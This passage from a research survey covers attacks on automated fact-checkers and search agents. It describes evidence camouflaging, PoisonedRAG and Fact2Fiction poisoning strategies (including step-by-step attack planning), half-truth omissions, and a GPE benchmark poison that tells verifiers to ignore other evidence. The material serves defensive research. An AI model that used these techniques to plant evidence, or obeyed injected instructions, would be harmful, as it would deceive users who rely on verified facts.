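The paraphrasing attack fails when every paraphrase keeps the decisive detail. It also depends somewhat on the wording of the claim. When claims were reworded after the attack, accuracy on supported claims was 61.6%, compared with 54.9% for the original wording. The attacker picks the paraphrase least relevant to one particular wording, so another wording may match it better. Planted evidence lost none of its effect in the same test.

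### Why an intact copy defeats the attack

All of these results come from replacing the original sentences. When Abdelnabi and Fritz added the paraphrases and left the originals in place, accuracy was 88.8% on supported claims and 71.0% on refuted claims, almost the same as the 89.0% and 71.2% without an attack. Accuracy on supported claims was also 88.8% when they added sentences with substituted words.

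Camouflaging a sentence makes it less relevant to the claim, so a retriever with access to both the altered sentence and the original will pick the original. A planted sentence, by contrast, is written so that the retriever will pick it over the original evidence.

To hide a fact, an attacker has to alter every copy that the retriever might select. If the attacker has a 50% chance of altering each copy, independently of the others, the chance of hiding a fact that appears in three places is 0.5³, or 12.5%. This holds only if the copies are under separate control. If ten websites automatically republish one agency's text, a change at the agency alters all ten. However, the copies don't need to come from separate investigations. An archive's snapshot of a page preserves the evidence as well as a second report would, even though it gives no new reason to believe what the page said.

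*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks where a critical fact is missing. The benchmark suppresses the fact in every response that would reveal it, including repeated reads, because one remaining exposure would be enough for the agent to recover it.

FEVER is close to a worst case for replacement, since it has a single collection and 87% of its claims rest on one sentence of evidence. A fact recorded only in a town council's minutes would be in a similar position. With the character attack, editing one sentence per claim lowered KGAT's overall accuracy to 53.7%, and editing five lowered it to 45.0%. The addition test is close to a best case because it guarantees that the original evidence remains, which resembles the situation of a widely reported event.

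Replacing a document may also be fairly easy. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) hide documents from retrievers built on large language models by adding a few words to the end of the text. An ordinary user could do this by editing a Wikipedia page or commenting on a discussion thread. A new embedding of the page then replaces the old one in the index.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the retriever, the rest of the collection or the future query. A language model writes sample queries. Using a surrogate retriever, the attacker then alternates between changing the words added to the document to move its embedding away from the queries and changing the queries to bring them closer again. The method relies on good retrievers placing texts on the same topic near each other, so words that push a document out of its topic on one retriever will probably do so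 on others. Li and colleagues report that the same added words worked across several popular retrievers.

Abdelnabi and Fritz stress that they observed the need to replace evidence only in the attacks they tried, and that a future attack might succeed by adding text that outranks the original. Some later attacks do suppress evidence by adding text. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* describes "jamming documents", which make correct evidence harder to find or use. In one case from *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, an added document cited an invented standards body and presented the question as a dispute between sources. The system still mentioned the correct answer but buried it among false alternatives, and the response's usefulness score fell from 5.0 to 2.8. Strictly, this is planting, because the attacker invents a reason for doubt and leaves the true evidence intact. It can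 still leave the checker without a verdict, which is the aim of camouflaging.

### Whether verifiers notice a gap

A verifier should answer Not Enough Information when the evidence lacks a detail needed to settle the claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova et al. (2022) tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT do this. They selected claims that all three models had judged correctly from FEVER and two other Wikipedia-based datasets. They then removed either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as a date, from the evidence and asked annotators whether the rest was enough to settle the claim.

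The models often failed to detect that evidence was missing. In 1,000 cases where all three classified the remaining evidence as sufficient, the annotators disagreed in 430. When all three classified it as insufficient, they were right in 972 of 1,000 cases. The researchers sampled equal numbers of cases from each level of model agreement, so these figures don't measure how often such errors occur in general.

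Missing adverbs were the hardest to notice, with 21% accuracy, and missing dates were the easiest, with 63%. One claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows that he revised it but not how much.

The three models made more errors when a whole sentence was missing from the evidence than when only part of one was. When all three agreed that the evidence was sufficient, they were wrong in 275 of 400 cases with a missing sentence (69%) and in 155 of 600 with a missing part (26%). The errors were most common in HoVer, a dataset whose claims combine facts from several articles. A verifier may find two of the three facts it needs and still classify the evidence as sufficient.

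This weakness can protect a system from camouflaging. The attack fails if the evidence originally supported a claim and the verifier still answers Supported after the detail is removed. But the verdict is no longer based on the evidence. The shortened sentence about Rutowski is equally consistent with "lightly revised", and a verifier that ignores the missing detail might accept that claim too.

Atanasova and colleagues trained models on incomplete evidence by removing details from training examples and relabelling an example as insufficient when the other two models agreed that it was. This raised BERT's F1 for recognising insufficient evidence on HoVer from 58.15 to 74.98 and slightly improved its ordinary verification score.

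Newer models still have the problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible. On 50 claims built from Wikipedia revisions, all with insufficient evidence, each model answered Supported or Refuted at least 24% of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra did better on real-world claims from AVeriTeC, making this error on three of 35 (8.6%), but that sample is small.

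Xu points out that a system can in principle repair missing evidence by retrieving more. That won't help if the attacker has altered every copy, and it is difficult even without an attacker. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with the full ones, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of their methods for repeated searching recovered the loss.

### When the claim and the evidence are both true

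The hardest case is a true claim that misleads by leaving something out. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who truthfully claims to have cut the national debt by 15% but omits that it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, still higher than at the start.

If an attacker hides the record of the earlier rise, the verifier receives only true sentences, and they entail the claim. "Supported" is then the correct verdict under the usual definition. A filter for false content has nothing to remove, and the remaining evidence contains no contradiction to prompt a closer look.

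Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built a system called TRACER to detect half-truths, which they define as accurate claims that omit "critical hidden evidence". This is information that would make the claim's implied message much less plausible. TRACER works in four steps:

1. It separates the evidence that the claim presents from relevant evidence that it leaves out.
2. It infers the message that the claim is meant to convey.
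3. It identifies the assumptions behind that message and looks for omitted evidence that bears on them.
4. It reconsiders the original verdict in light of that evidence.

In one example, HiSS, another checker, had labelled as true the claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". TRACER inferred that the claim blamed Obama's policies, found evidence that prices had risen faster under the previous president, and changed the verdict to half-true. On 2,000 political claims, adding TRACER to HiSS raised F1 on half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5.

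TRACER assumes that the system already has the full evidence, including the omitted facts. *Debating the Unspoken* relaxes this assumption with RADAR, in which one language-model role argues for the claim, another looks for missing context and a third judges the debate. With GPT-4o mini, RADAR had an F1 of 61.1 on half-truths when given all the evidence and 56.5 when given 20 retrieved passages. Two competing systems scored 34.1 and 39.7 with retrieved passages. But the collection still contained the omitted facts, so the test measured ordinary retrieval failures. If an attacker had removed those facts, the role that looks for missing context could have flagged a possible omission but not confirmed it.

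*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) detects misleading news headlines and previews by comparing the impression they give with the full article. This method also depends on having the complete text, but a fact-checker rarely has a single document known to be complete.

Models can give the wrong verdict even when they have complete evidence. Xu gave the four newer models the annotators' evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting or cherry-picked. The models still answered Supported or Refuted on 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims, although the instructions explained the correct label and gave three worked examples.

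An attacker can also mislead a system by adding true documents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave search agents accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. One agent, asked for the official winner of a Best Picture award, found a document about the film that the presenters had first announced by mistake. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points. On one benchmark, it fell from 65.0% to 52.7% for GPT-5 mini but only from 74.3% to 71.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the extra documents raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%.

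These agents answered questions rather than verifying claims. The researchers also mixed the documents into the search results themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether such pages would rank well on the web. When GPT-5 mini was told to check exactly what each document supported, the rate at which it adopted the wrong answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. The same instruction would do less against the debt claim, because a report of the 15% cut supports exactly what the politician said.

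## Checkers that split claims into questions and explain their verdicts

PoisonedRAG and most of the earlier planting attacks targeted systems that search once, using the claim or question itself as the query. In an agentic fact-checker, a language model writes the search queries, reads the results and may search again before it gives a verdict. The formula for the verdict then becomes:

verdict = *V*(*c*, *R*(*q*₁, *E*), *R*(*q*₂, *E*), …, *R*(*q*ₙ, *E*))

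An attacker who knows only the claim *c* has to guess the queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ.

### How DEFAME and InFact check a claim

Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, describe a system that checks text and images in six stages:

1. A language model plans which searches to run.
2. The system runs them. A web search returns three pages, and other tools search for images or estimate where a photograph comes from.
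3. The model summarises each result and discards those that don't help.
4. It works out step by step what the evidence implies for the claim.
5. It chooses a verdict.
6. It writes a short justification with links to the main evidence.

If the verdict is Not Enough Information, the system returns to the first stage, for up to three rounds in total. Limiting it to one round lowered accuracy on the MOCHEG dataset from 59.2% to 47.7%, whereas replacing the planning stage with a fixed schedule lowered it only to 58.7%.

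The system stops searching once it reaches a firm verdict, so a planted text that seems to settle the claim in the first round could keep it from looking further. DEFAME sometimes stops too early even without an attack. Braun and colleagues identified premature judgment as one of five common causes of error in 119 wrong verdicts.

InFact is a version of DEFAME that its developers adapted for a 2024 competition on AVeriTeC, where it came first among 21 systems. The competition scored pairs of questions and answers, so InFact splits the claim into a list of questions, searches for an answer to each and combines the answers into a verdict. DEFAME chooses its next searches based on what it has already found, rather than from a fixed list.

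Searching helps most with recent claims. On 300 claims from after GPT-4o's training data ended, DEFAME reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o alone. But searching also makes DEFAME dependent on what it finds, and it has no ratings of source credibility. It relies instead on finding a variety of sources and on the search engine's own checks.

### How a question can expose a false story

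He and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit of splitting claims into questions with a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker using PoisonedRAG would plant texts about the claim as a whole, such as one in which Connery's friends confirm that he wrote the letter. An agentic fact-checker might ask what kind of source first published the story. The planted text doesn't answer this question, but the genuine evidence shows that the story came from Scoopertino, a website that publishes satirical news about Apple.

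Splitting the claim into questions could protect the system in two ways. The retriever may pass over the planted text because it doesn't match the question. Even if the text is retrieved for some questions, an accurate answer to another can reveal that the planted story is false.

Suppose that three questions could each expose a false claim, and that the attacker has an 80% chance of controlling the answer to each, independently of the others. The chance of controlling all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. This is a best case for the defender, because one planted text may answer several questions, and the model may ignore the one answer the attacker doesn't control.

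The protection should also be weaker for true claims. An attacker who wants a false claim accepted has to deal with every question that could expose it, but one convincing false answer may be enough to discredit a true claim. The success rates He and colleagues report combine both kinds of attack.

### The protection in practice

To test the idea, He and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against DEFAME, InFact and a simple system that searches once with the whole claim. For each AVeriTeC claim, they planted texts equal to between 1% and 8% of the clean evidence. The clean evidence averaged 823 texts, so they planted about 8 to 66 texts per claim.

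| System | Success rate at 1% | Success rate at 8% | Planted share of retrieved texts at 1% | Planted share at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 57.4% | 69.1% | 88.1% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 65.6% | 83.9% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 63.2% |

At the higher rate, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 15 percentage points lower against DEFAME than against the simple system, and 12 points lower against InFact. That is a real benefit, but the attack still reversed more than two in five verdicts. The success rates of cruder attacks fell further. At 8%, planted instructions to return a particular verdict worked on 40.0% of claims against the simple system, 21.2% against DEFAME and 13.9% against InFact.

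The figures support only part of the explanation. InFact retrieved far fewer planted texts, as expected if the texts matched its questions poorly. DEFAME retrieved nearly as many as the simple system, yet the attack succeeded against it less often than against InFact. The way DEFAME uses evidence must have helped, possibly through its further rounds of search. The systems also differ in more than claim splitting, and the three sets of test claims were not identical because the researchers tested each system on claims it had judged correctly beforehand.

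Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested the effect of splitting separately from retrieval by giving every method the same three documents per claim. They then replaced some of the documents with poisoned ones. One method, SAFE, breaks a claim into separate facts and judges each in turn. Another asks the model for a direct verdict. Accuracy was low even on clean evidence because there were six possible verdicts, from true to false plus uncertain.

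Replacing one of the three documents with a PoisonedRAG text lowered accuracy more for SAFE than for direct verdicts with both models. With GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 21.2% for SAFE and from 50.2% to 37.9% for direct verdicts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 46.2% to 28.4% for SAFE and from 52.7% to 39.3% for direct verdicts. On clean evidence with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE also used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per correct verdict as direct checking did.

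SAFE was no worse than direct verdicts at judging individual facts. Under the same attack, GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 50.4% of 355 facts taken from the claims when it used SAFE, and 47.9% when it gave direct verdicts. Much of the damage may therefore occur when SAFE combines its answers, since one wrong answer can change the overall verdict from "false" to "half true".

In this experiment the checker could not retrieve new documents to answer its questions, so asking where the Connery story came from could not have led it to Scoopertino. Together, the two studies suggest that splitting a claim helps because it prompts searches that find genuine evidence. Judging the same poisoned documents one fact at a time gives little protection.

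### How Fact2Fiction anticipates the questions

An attacker can also split the claim into questions. Fact2Fiction, which He and colleagues presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, plants evidence for the questions the system is likely to generate. The attacker first gets the system's verdict and justification for the claim, which some public services, including the Grok and Perplexity bots on X, provide to anyone who asks.

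A language model in the role of planner then prepares the attack:

1. It splits the claim into as many as ten questions.
2. For each question, it chooses a false answer that contradicts the reasons in the justification and agrees with the other false answers.
3. It gives each question a weight according to how relevant it is to the justification, and shares out the planted texts in proportion.
4. It guesses up to five search queries that the target might use for each question.

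A second role writes the texts, each at most 30 words long, and puts one of the guessed queries at the front of each. If *m* is the total number of texts and *w*ₖ is the weight of question *k*, that question receives about:

*m*ₖ = *m* × *w*ₖ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

With eight texts and three questions weighted 5, 2 and 1, the questions would get five texts, two texts and one.

The researchers show how the attack uses the justification with the false claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening. The target system rejected the claim because the bill affirms people's right to grow food for themselves and to trade it. Fact2Fiction attacks that reason by planning an answer about strict registration rules for sharing and trading food, whereas an attacker who hadn't read the justification might plant a general statement that the bill restricts gardening. Fact2Fiction also plants fewer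 texts for questions such as how the public reacted to the bill, because the justification doesn't depend on the answers.

The attack removed most of the advantage that splitting had provided. At 1%, it succeeded about as often against DEFAME (42.4%) and InFact (46.0%) as against the simple system (43.4%). At 8%, the rates were 63.6%, 59.9% and 65.7%, respectively. Counting every wrong verdict, including Not Enough Information, DEFAME failed on 74.7% of claims and InFact on 77.0% under the 8% attack.

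Fact2Fiction also needed far fewer texts than PoisonedRAG, which had to plant texts equal to 16% of the clean evidence to match what Fact2Fiction achieved with 2% on DEFAME and 1% on InFact. The content of the texts explains part of the difference. At 1% on DEFAME, the two attacks got almost the same share of planted texts retrieved, but Fact2Fiction's success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher.

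### What each part of the attack added

He and colleagues removed one part of the planning at a time. Without answer planning, the attack gave false answers without using the justification. Without budget planning, every question got the same number of texts. Without query planning, each text began with the whole claim, as in PoisonedRAG. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Version of the attack | DEFAME at 1% | DEFAME at 8% | InFact at 1% | InFact at 8% |
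|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 63.6% | 46.0% | 59.9% |
| Without answer planning | 40.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Without budget planning | 34.6% | 59.6% | 33.6% | 56.9% |
| Without query planning | 39.4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 45.3% |

When the attacker had few texts, how it divided them among the questions mattered most. Eight texts can't cover ten questions, and an equal split wastes some of them on questions that don't affect the verdict. With an equal split at 1%, Fact2Fiction did barely better than PoisonedRAG on DEFAME and slightly worse on InFact. At 8%, the attacker had enough texts for every question, and guessing the search queries became the most valuable part of the attack.

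These tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for both the attacker and the targets. The attack succeeded less often against stronger models. At 1%, it succeeded on 24.4% of claims when DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 25.5% when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, three to four points more than PoisonedRAG. At 8%, it succeeded on about 46% of claims with both models, compared with 29% for PoisonedRAG.

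Attackers can use better models as well. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the evidence against DEFAME running on GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose from 42.4% to 50.9% at 1%, and from 63.6% to 70.6% at 8%.

### Whether to hide the justification

He and colleagues conclude that justifications involve a trade-off between transparency and security, because they increased the attack's success rate by up to 12.4 points when texts were scarce. The largest gain came from budget planning on InFact at 1%. With twice as many texts, the gain fell to 1.9 points on InFact but stayed at about eight on DEFAME.

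The justification itself probably contributes less than 12.4 points, because that figure comes from a comparison with an equal split. An attacker who had never seen the justification could still guess that the wording of a bill matters more than the public's reaction to it. Using the justification to plan the false answers also added 1.5 points on DEFAME and 2.6 on InFact at 1%, and 3.7 and 6.6 points at 8%.

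The experiments removed these two uses separately, so the effect of hiding the justification altogether is uncertain. If the two losses at 8% add up, an attack without any justification would still succeed on about 56% of claims against DEFAME and 50% against InFact, both higher than PoisonedRAG's rates. At 1%, the combined losses would erase Fact2Fiction's lead over PoisonedRAG, so hiding the justification might matter most against an attacker who can plant only a few texts.

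Hiding justifications would also take away what professional users need most. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in the summer of 2024. They concluded that an explanation should trace the system's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information, so that a fact-checker can repeat the check. An attacker can use the same details to choose which evidence to contradict.

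Fact-checkers have good reason to want explanations. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which professional journalists found that an automated tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. A user who sees only the verdicts can't tell which to reject. In the Connery case, a justification that names Scoopertino lets a reader quickly confirm that the site is satirical, and one that relies on unnamed friends of the actor should make the reader suspicious.

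That benefit depends on readers checking. In one study that Warren and colleagues describe, explanations made people more likely to rely on an AI system when it was wrong. In another, written explanations helped ordinary people identify false information but did not help journalists. Braun and colleagues found that people rated DEFAME's reports as better at justifying their verdicts than GPT-4o's reasoning without search. But the raters judged whether the report's evidence was enough to reach the verdict, and well-written planted evidence would also meet that standard.

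Another weakness of secrecy is that a public service that stopped explaining its verdicts would deprive all its readers of the explanations, while a determined attacker could still get a fair substitute. The code for DEFAME is public, so an attacker can run a copy and read its justifications in private. An attacker targeting a different checker could use any capable model as a stand-in.

### An attack that needs no justification from the target

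*ADMIT* shows how well an attack can work when it uses a proxy verifier's justification instead of the target's. One test targeted a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning, searching and reading the results. It wrote its own queries and retrieved five passages per search. With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, the success rate was higher than against GPT-4o with a single search.

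Letting the agent choose its own queries made little difference, because its searches found at least 98% of the planted passages. The attacker had put queries at the front of each passage, and these were evidently close enough to the agent's own for the searches to match them. Many of the claims were also short statements of a single fact, so there was little to split. Each search returned only five passages, so the planted ones may also have displaced genuine evidence.

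These results are not directly comparable with those for Fact2Fiction because the two studies used different claims. AVeriTeC's claims come from real fact-checks that took several questions to settle, and an agent might resist ADMIT better on such claims.

Models trained to reason at length before answering were more resistant on some benchmarks. On SciFact, with ten passages retrieved and up to five of them planted, ADMIT succeeded 66% to 69% of the time against o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, compared with 82% against GPT-4o and 79% to 97% against five open models without this training. But on Climate-FEVER, ADMIT succeeded against QwQ 85% of the time, about as often as against the most vulnerable of those open models.

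### Search agents built on the models of 2026

Newer agents seem to resist false evidence somewhat better. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested five agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with half of the content contaminated. Their average drift rate, a measure of how often the false content misled them, was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for an older group of models.

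Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten recent agents on requests for product recommendations. They added 770 pages about invented brands to some 72,000 real web pages. The agents could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. When Claude Opus 4.8 came across planted content that only praised an invented brand, it endorsed the brand 29.7% of the time. The rate rose to 51.6% when the pages added apparent ratings, certificates and reports. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 33.3% and 46.8%.

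The researchers tested two of the models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, both as agents that searched in several steps and as versions that searched once, read the top pages and then had to answer. The agents endorsed fewer invented brands, even on queries where both versions had seen planted pages, but they were hardly better at recognising that the evidence was unreliable.

Explicit reasoning also helped. With reasoning switched on, Kimi-K3 endorsed an invented brand in 38.1% of cases, down from 47.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 34.2%, down from 50.3%. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, reasoning had made Qwen-turbo more likely to accept false evidence, but that model could not search for other evidence, and reasoning may be more useful when a model can.

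More searching doesn't guarantee a better answer. *The Synthetic Web* reports that one false article at the top of the search results misled GPT-5 and other models. Some agents failed after very few searches because they settled on an answer too soon, while others failed after a great many because they couldn't combine what they had found. The agents' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply.

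Recommending a product also differs from checking a claim. No honest page refutes an invented brand, whereas the Connery story had a traceable origin. In both tasks, though, the agent has to think to ask where the information comes from. Bi and colleagues counted how often agents that had seen planted content searched for independent information on the brand and then opened a new, genuine source. The ten agents did so in about 2% of cases with ordinary instructions, and in 17% when the instructions warned them about manipulated pages.

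## How verifiers weigh conflicting evidence

Planted evidence often leaves a verifier with conflicting information. Sometimes the retrieved texts contradict each other, as when one page dates *Reign Over Me* to 2007 and another to 2010. In other cases the texts contradict what the verifier's language model learned in training, as they would if every page gave 2010 but the model had learned 2007.

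### What a sound verifier should do

Probability theory offers a standard for both kinds of conflict. Write the chance that a claim is true as odds. Then:

odds after reading = odds before reading × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

The odds before reading come from what the model already knows. Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a text like this would exist if the claim were true divided by the chance if the claim were false. A supporting text has a ratio above 1, and a refuting text has one below 1. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the texts are independent.

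Suppose a model gives a surprising claim a 1% chance of being true, and a news report supports it. If such reports appear for 80% of true claims of this kind and 2% of false ones, a report is 40 times as likely to appear when the claim is true, and the chance rises to about 29%. A second, independent report raises it to about 94%, but a copy of the first leaves it at 29%. If someone would have published the first report whether or not the claim was true, the report is not evidence for the claim, and the chance stays at 1%.

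The reports could be worded the same way in all of these cases, so a sound verifier has to consider who published each one and whether they are independent, not just how many there are. If both sides are about equally strong, it should report the conflict, as the fourth verdict in AVeriTeC allows. When the evidence contradicts the model's memory, the verifier should weigh that memory by how reliable it is, giving it a lot of weight on the release year of an old film and little on yesterday's election.

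Language models follow this standard in some respects. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that correct evidence raised models' confidence in the right answer on every dataset tested, and that conflicting evidence lowered it.

Some systems build part of the standard into their design. In *CoVer* (2026), a language model labels each piece of evidence as supporting, refuting or irrelevant and scores its quality, partly by the authority of its source. A fixed rule combines the results and drops weak items, and the model then judges the claim against what remains. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checks each claim separately against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia and shows the user where they disagree. Its models were most confident when all three sources agreed. Altering only Wikipedia might therefore leave a visible disagreement, but the same story planted in all three sources would look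 like a consensus.

### Planted refutations of true claims

Most planting experiments try to get false claims accepted. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried to discredit 150 true FEVER claims. They wrote a counterclaim for each by hand, for instance by changing Shane Black's birth year from 1961 to 1950. They then used GPT-2 to generate evidence for the counterclaims and added it to the original evidence. KGAT's accuracy fell as they added more generated sentences, but the attack had only limited success. In a similar earlier experiment by Du and colleagues, accuracy had risen slightly.

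Some of the planted evidence was poor. When GPT-2 was asked to support the counterclaim that *In the End* had bad reviews, it wrote that the reviews were generally positive. Some counterclaims also didn't contradict the original claim. For example, Jack Falahee can be both an actor and a singer.

To test the planted evidence on its own, the researchers first removed the true evidence. KGAT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 42.0%, and 86.4% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information. When they replaced the true evidence with the planted sentences, accuracy was higher, at 52.6%, probably because some of those sentences supported the true claims. Only 38.4% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Information, and most of the rest became Refuted, so many of the planted sentences worked as refutations.

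With the true evidence back in place, KGAT often kept its verdict of Supported even when planted refutations outnumbered the genuine support. The researchers give four examples:

| True claim | Planted alternative | Planted sentences retrieved | Confidence in "Supported" before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *House* is a medical drama | It is a sitcom | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fox 2000 Pictures released *Soul Food* | Columbia Pictures released it | 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
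| DC Comics publishes Black Canary | Marvel publishes it | 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Tim Roth is an English actor | He is American | 4 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that verifiers "might be looking for any agreement with the evidence" and neglecting what opposes the claim. KGAT's training included no contradictory evidence, so it may have learned to look for one sentence that matches the claim. This would also explain why a single planted sentence so often got a false claim accepted even though the true refutation was still in the evidence.

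These results could instead be a sign of robustness, since KGAT gave the right verdict each time. The planted sentences also deserved little trust, because the four about Tim Roth each gave a different birth year, ranging from 1941 to 1971, and the three about *Soul Food* each gave a different release year. A careful reader would notice these contradictions, but there is no sign that KGAT detected them. A robust verifier should also be hard to mislead about both true and false claims, and KGAT was easy to mislead about false ones.

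That asymmetry favours the researchers' explanation, with two reservations. If KGAT detected only agreement, its confidence should not have fallen as far as it did for Black Canary and Tim Roth, so the opposing sentences had some effect. KGAT also uses BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and may already have associated Tim Roth with England. The researchers say the pattern appeared in many cases but give no count.

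### Repetition, named sources and detail

Using invented subjects removes the influence of memory. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, took this approach with 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and the like. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the effect:

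source preference = *P*(answer A, with sources named) − *P*(answer A, without sources)

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. They generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Repetition could overturn this ranking of sources. When a table from one social media account appeared twice, every model favoured it over a government agency's table. The preference shifted by 30.04 points on average, almost as much as when two different accounts each supplied a copy (33.90 points). Naming both accounts above a single table shifted it by only 6.17 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, although a copy from the same source adds no evidence.

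Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one comparison, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B by 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for a government source over an unnamed one. That preference is useful only if the source is real, and an attacker can easily put an agency's name on a page.

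The models also rarely declined to answer. When no sources were named, "Can't be answered" was the only justified choice. Llama 3.1 8B gave it an average probability of 1.5%, and Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest, 59.4%. The models had to answer immediately, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

KGAT tended to give more weight to one agreeing sentence than to several opposing ones, whereas these language models tended to favor whichever text appeared more often. Extra copies of a planted text may therefore help an attacker more against a language model than against KGAT.

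*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that making a page more relevant to the question greatly increased its influence on models. Many stylistic changes of the kind that sway human readers had no effect or made the page less convincing.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that ChatGPT accepted detailed evidence that contradicted its memory but largely ignored evidence that stated only an answer. When the researchers split the evidence ChatGPT had relied on into fragments, it switched to the other answer, whose evidence was still intact, in 38.2% of cases. This favours attackers, who can put all their evidence into one passage, while the true facts may be scattered over several pages. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but detail also seems to matter in more recent experiments.

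### Accuracy as the poisoned share grows

GPE, the July 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues, measures how verifiers perform as more of their evidence becomes false. It has 638 claims about subjects such as politics, medicine, history and celebrity news. Every verifier receives the same three documents per claim, with none, one, two or all of them poisoned, so the results reflect how it weighs evidence rather than how well it searches.

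The benchmark uses four types of poison:

- FakeGPT produces fluent, misleading passages written to persuade a language model.
- PoisonedRAG produces documents that argue for a chosen wrong verdict.
- The Adaptive Tampering Attack (ATA) takes a real document and changes decisive details, such as a name, date or quantity.
- Ignore Injection poses as an official document and tells the verifier to disregard the other evidence.

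The researchers tested two methods besides direct verdicts and SAFE's fact-by-fact checking. RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim, then judges them. STEEL assesses the evidence in stages and makes its final decision without the original documents.

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the correct one of six labels, with GPT-5.4 as the model.

| Method and type of poison | No poisoned documents | One | Two | Three |
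|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ATA | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| RAFTS, ATA | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| SAFE, ATA | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| STEEL, ATA | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Direct, Ignore Injection | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| STEEL, Ignore Injection | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

ATA was the most damaging attack overall. Averaged across both models, all four methods and all proportions of poisoned documents, accuracy was 19.4% under ATA and between 24.3% and 29.6% under the other attacks. A tampered document keeps the style and most of the content of a genuine one, so the verifier has few cues for detecting it.

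One tampered document lowered accuracy considerably, even though two genuine ones remained. Replacing a document also removes true evidence, which could have caused part of the loss. STEEL's results under Ignore Injection suggest that this effect was small. When instructions replaced two of its three documents, its accuracy with GPT-5.4 fell by only 0.6 percentage points. Two tampered documents lowered it by 36.8 points, so the false content must have caused most of that loss.

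Wang and colleagues also calculated a score that gives partial credit on a five-step scale from false to true. A verdict one step from the right label earns 75% of the credit, and a verdict two steps away earns 50%. With one tampered document, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 on this score, a much smaller drop than in exact accuracy. Many of its verdicts had probably moved to a nearby label, as one might expect from a method that argues both sides. Calling a false claim "half true" is a milder error than calling it true, but it may still be enough for an attacker's purposes.

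No method was best in every setting. RAFTS did worst with GPT-5.4 and one poisoned document, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three poisoned documents, it did best against every type of poison except Ignore Injection. STEEL resisted planted instructions but not false facts.

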